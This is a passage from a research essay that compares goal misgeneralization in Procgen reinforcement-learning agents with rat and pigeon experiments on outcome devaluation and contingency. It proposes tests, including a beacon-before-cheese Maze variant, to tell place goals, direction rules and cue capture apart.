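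These robots never had a reward to predict, so no place could have gained value for them as a lever does for a rat. A learner can come to go competently to an object's old place as long as the object and place coincide in training and the learner can use the place. So although the CoinRun agent did learn from reward, its run to the end of the level is weak evidence that learned value attracted it there. Such an attraction is still possible in Procgen, since different kinds of training can produce similar behaviour. The robots also copied people who were trying to reach the objects, so a purpose shaped the demonstrations even without reward.

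## Experiments that would tell the descriptions apart

A rat that presses a lever for food may want the food, or it may press only because pressing used to work. Watching it under the usual conditions doesn't show which, just as watching an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels doesn't show what it is pursuing. To find out, psychologists change the value of the food or the effect of pressing and see whether the rat changes its behaviour.

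### Spoiling the food and breaking the link

In *outcome devaluation*, a rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable, either by feeding the rat until it is full or, as *Navigation through the complex world* (2023) describes, by pairing the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the rat ill. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing no longer brings food. According to *Predictive representations* (2024), a rat that presses to get the food should now press less, while a rat that presses out of habit should keep pressing, because nothing has devalued the pressing itself.

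No food arrives during the test, because otherwise even a rat acting from habit could press, get food it now dislikes and learn from that to stop. Rats tend to press less after moderate training and to carry on pressing after extensive training.

The other test changes the *contingency*, the link between the action and the outcome. The experimenter may deliver the food whether or not the rat presses, or cancel it when the animal acts, as in the omission experiments with pigeons.

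Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, hold that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it brings about an outcome and a desire for that outcome. Devaluing the outcome changes the desire, and changing the contingency between action and outcome should change the belief.

One of their examples, an experiment by Hershberger, is close to the Procgen case. Chicks kept approaching a food bowl although doing so lost them food. Allen and Bekoff had suggested that the chicks still got food often enough, about 30% of the time, to keep believing that approaching worked. Heyes and Dickinson reply that behaviour under such rules runs in cycles. They show the record of a pigeon that pecked at a light and lost its food, stopped pecking, got food again and resumed pecking, twice within 40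 trials. The pigeon resumed pecking because holding back had worked, which is hard to explain by a belief that pecking brings food. The chicks approached the food's location rather than a separate signal, so an omission rule can also test attraction to a place.

An animal that doesn't change its behavior may still have a goal. Rats that learned to work for sugar solution while hungry did not adjust their behavior when experimenters made them thirsty instead, unless they had previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Heyes and Dickinson warn that an experimenter who didn't know this would wrongly conclude that the rats had no goal.

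A drop in lever pressing after the food is spoiled may also mislead. Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, argue that hunger and thirst affect goal-directed actions through two processes, one of which depends on Pavlovian associations between the surroundings and the food. A rat might therefore press less because the box has become less exciting, regardless of what it knows about the lever. Experimenters can guard against this by training the rat to perform two actions for two different foods in the same box, then spoiling only one food.

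### What goes wrong with frozen weights

If an experimenter changes the coin's reward from 10 to −10 and then runs the trained CoinRun agent, it will act exactly as before, because its weights are fixed and the reward doesn't appear in the frame it sees. An agent that sought out coins perfectly would also act as before, so its behavior would count as habitual by the standard used for rats.

Continuing to train the agent after the change would let it learn about the change, but reward eventually alters habits too, so an eventual shift in behavior would prove little. The procedure used with rats suggests a better design, in which the agent learns the new value in one setting and is then tested in another without further learning.

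An experimenter could train a finished CoinRun agent further in small rooms where touching a coin subtracts 10 points and the coin appears equally often on the agent's left and right. Once the agent avoided coins there, the experimenter would freeze its weights and return it to ordinary levels. A second copy of the agent would train in the same rooms with a different harmful object in place of the coin, to separate the effect of the coin from that of the extra training on any change in behavior.

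The experimenter also has to spoil the outcome being tested as the goal. Making coins harmful shouldn't change the agent's run if its goal is the end of the level or if it follows a rule of moving right, so this wouldn't tell the two apart. To test for a place goal, the experimenter has to penalize reaching the place, for instance by penalizing the agent for touching a copy of the end wall that it can approach from either side. An experimenter who spoiled only the coin could make the same mistake as one who tested thirsty rats without letting them drink the solution first.

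The tests are worth running even though these agents are trained with PPO, which is model-free. Researchers often model goal-directed behaviour as planning with a model of the world and habit as model-free learning, but *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out that more recent accounts question this pairing and link habits to repetition instead. A network trained without a model may also learn to plan internally.

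### Deep networks that have taken these tests

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, ran a version of outcome devaluation on a simulated robot with a camera. It moved through a T-shaped maze where the left exit paid 1,000 points and the right exit 500. The robot combined a habitual signal z_h, computed from what it saw, with a goal-directed signal z_g, which it found by searching for behaviour that should lead to a view matching a goal image. It weighted each by its precision:

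z = (w_h z_h + w_g z_g) / (w_h + w_g), where w = 1/σ²

If the habitual signal's standard deviation σ is half that of the other signal, it gets four times the weight, or 80% of the total.

The researchers then cut the left exit's reward to zero and switched the goal image from the left exit to the right. They looked at the next two trials of 50 separately trained robots. After 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training, the robots mostly changed to the right exit immediately. After 160,000 or 320,000 steps, the change was less marked. Some robots set off to the left and then turned round.

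This matches the pattern in rats, but the researchers built both kinds of control into the robot and set its target exit by changing the image. Their experiment tests how the two kinds of control jointly guide the robot. It can't show whether a network without a goal input, like those trained on Procgen, has developed a goal of its own.

Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, tested a changed contingency. Their agent has two recurrent networks, a simple default policy π₀ and a more flexible policy π that chooses the actions. Training tries to maximize

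E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

Here E[R] is expected reward, L(π₀) measures how complex the default policy is, L(π | π₀) measures how far the flexible policy departs from it, and λ sets the weight on both L terms. The agent first received reward for one action and later received it regardless of what it did. The longer the first phase lasted, the more slowly the agent gave up the action. Disabling the default policy weakened this effect.

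Another of their simulations shows that a habit need not be a direction rule. The agent learned to go to whichever of two places a signal indicated, and the signal indicated one place more often than the other. When the researchers disabled the flexible network, the agent ignored the signal and always went to the more frequent place. This was a habit because it took no account of the current goal, but it still led to a particular location. A Maze agent that failed a devaluation test could likewise be following a place rule.

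### Predictions for the Procgen agents

The table compares three descriptions of the CoinRun agent. CoinRun has no separate cue, so "cue capture" here means that the learned value of the end wall draws the agent towards it.

| Test | Place goal | Direction rule | Cue capture | Run on Procgen agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the object | Goes to the usual place | Moves right | Goes to the wall | Yes, in CoinRun and Maze |
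| Move a permeable end wall to the middle and leave open ground past the old end | Passes the wall, stops at the old end | Passes both | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Not by Langosco and colleagues, who left the wall in place |
| Start the agent beyond the old location | Turns back | Moves further away | Turns back if the wall is in view | Not by Langosco and colleagues |
| Make the object harmful in its usual place and continue training | Gives up the whole run at about the same time | Stops moving right near the end first | Turns away wherever the wall appears | Not by Langosco and colleagues |
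| Continue training, but withhold reward whenever the agent approaches the location | Approach fades | Running right fades | Approach keeps returning while the wall still predicts reward | Not by Langosco and colleagues |

Removing the object can provide evidence against a coin goal, but it can't distinguish between these three descriptions. Shah and colleagues ran this kind of test by hiding the coin, and Trim and Grayston did so by using mazes without an explicit goal.

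Moving the wall is more informative than deleting it, because without a wall the agent might see nothing to show that it had reached the old end. A fair test of a place goal would need some other feature from training there, such as a distinctive background.

Starting the agent beyond the old location is the easiest of the missing tests because it requires no retraining. The agents that went through the permeable wall kept going, but they were already moving right. Starting them at rest, with the wall visible on their left, would show whether they turn towards it.

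The predictions for a harmful object are the least certain. If a target guides the whole run, it should lose its influence everywhere at once when it becomes harmful. If the agent follows a direction rule instead, penalties at the end should first make it less likely to make the moves just before them. But one network produces all the moves, so a change near the end of the level could spread to the start under either description.

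An agent can also stay attracted to what used to be rewarded without any capture. Brown and Young trained maze agents on one object, then on a second for another 3 million steps. The agents still valued features of the first object, even those the second lacked. An experimenter would therefore need to keep training long enough to tell ordinary retention from an attraction that survives repeated losses.

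An account based on underspecification makes no prediction for the first three tests, because altering a level after training doesn't change which policies the training levels allowed.

The account does predict a change if further training penalizes one of those policies enough. If the coin became harmful but stayed at the end of the level, avoiding coins and avoiding the end would still earn the same reward. The experimenter would have to put harmful coins elsewhere as well to find out which the agent had learned.

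### A beacon before the cheese

Unlike the lever experiment, none of these tests puts the signal and the reward in different places. A modified Maze game could do this, but the experimenter would have to train new agents, because the existing ones have never seen a predictive signal of this kind.

The mouse starts in a maze with no cheese. After a random wait of 50 to 150 steps, a coloured lamp, the *beacon*, lights up on a random free square 5 to 15 steps from the mouse. It stays lit for 15 steps. The cheese appears in the top-right corner as soon as the beacon goes out, so a network without memory can learn that the beacon predicts the cheese. Reaching the cheese gives 10 points and ends the episode. Touching the beacon has no effect.

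The best policy is to go to the corner and wait. The beacon comes before the cheese and lies apart from it, and the mouse doesn't need to approach the beacon to get the cheese. A mouse that leaves the corner for a beacon 12 steps away will reach the cheese 12 steps late.

Arriving late has to lose the mouse enough reward for it to learn from the loss. With a discount factor of 0.999, reaching the cheese 15 steps late reduces its value by only about 1.5%, and a mouse might keep visiting the beacon because so small a loss barely affects training. A penalty for each step solves this. Brown and Young used a penalty of 0.1 per step when the goal was worth 1. With cheese worth 10, the same penalty would raise the loss from a 15-step delay to about 16% of the cheese's value. The experimenter should train some agents with the penalty and some without it.

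**Measure.** Let d₀ be the number of steps from the mouse to the lamp when it lights up, and d_min the smallest such distance while it stays lit. The approach score is

A = (d₀ − d_min) / d₀

A mouse that starts 12 steps away and comes within 3 steps scores 0.75. Counting only touches would miss this approach. Townsend and Smith found a rat that hardly ever pressed the lever but kept sniffing it and turning towards it. They recommend classifying rats as sign-trackers if at least 75% of their behaviour is directed at the cue.

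**Controls.** A second lamp lights up just as often and for just as long, but no cheese follows it and the wait resumes. The main result is the difference between the average scores for the two lamps:

S = A(beacon) − A(control lamp)

Approaching the control lamp costs the mouse less, since no cheese is about to appear, so any bias from this works against finding sign-tracking.

The lamps should swap colours in half the training runs, in case agents favour one colour. Neither lamp should look like cheese, or the mouse may mistake it for cheese. In a comparison group, both lamps light up at times unrelated to the cheese, so S should be close to 0.

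The experimenter also needs an agent that is sure to be drawn to the beacon, to check that the measure can detect the attraction. Adding the beacon's learned value to the scores of moves towards it, as in the rat model with a high ω, should produce such an agent.

**Expected results.** These predictions are for agents that have learned to collect the cheese:

| Description | S without a step charge | S with the charge and longer training |
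|---|---|---|
| Place goal | About 0 | About 0 |
| Location heuristic | About 0 | About 0 |
| Cue capture | Positive | Stays positive |
| Underspecification, with slow learning about small losses | Possibly positive | Falls towards 0 |

A place goal and a location heuristic both keep the mouse in the corner, so the experiment can't separate them.

Ordinary PPO gives little reason to expect a positive S. The beacon lights up regardless of what the mouse does, so the rise in the critic's estimate strengthens whichever moves came just before it, whatever their direction. If S were close to 0 in the PPO agents and clearly positive in the agent with the built-in attraction, cue capture would be a less likely explanation of why agents run to the end of a CoinRun level, because PPO would have failed to produce cue capture even with a separate signal to approach.

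If S stayed positive despite the penalty, the experimenter could continue training but cancel the cheese whenever the mouse touched the beacon. If the mouse stopped touching the beacon for good, it would have learned from the loss, but if it stopped, collected cheese for a while and then returned to the beacon, it would be repeating the pigeon's cycle.
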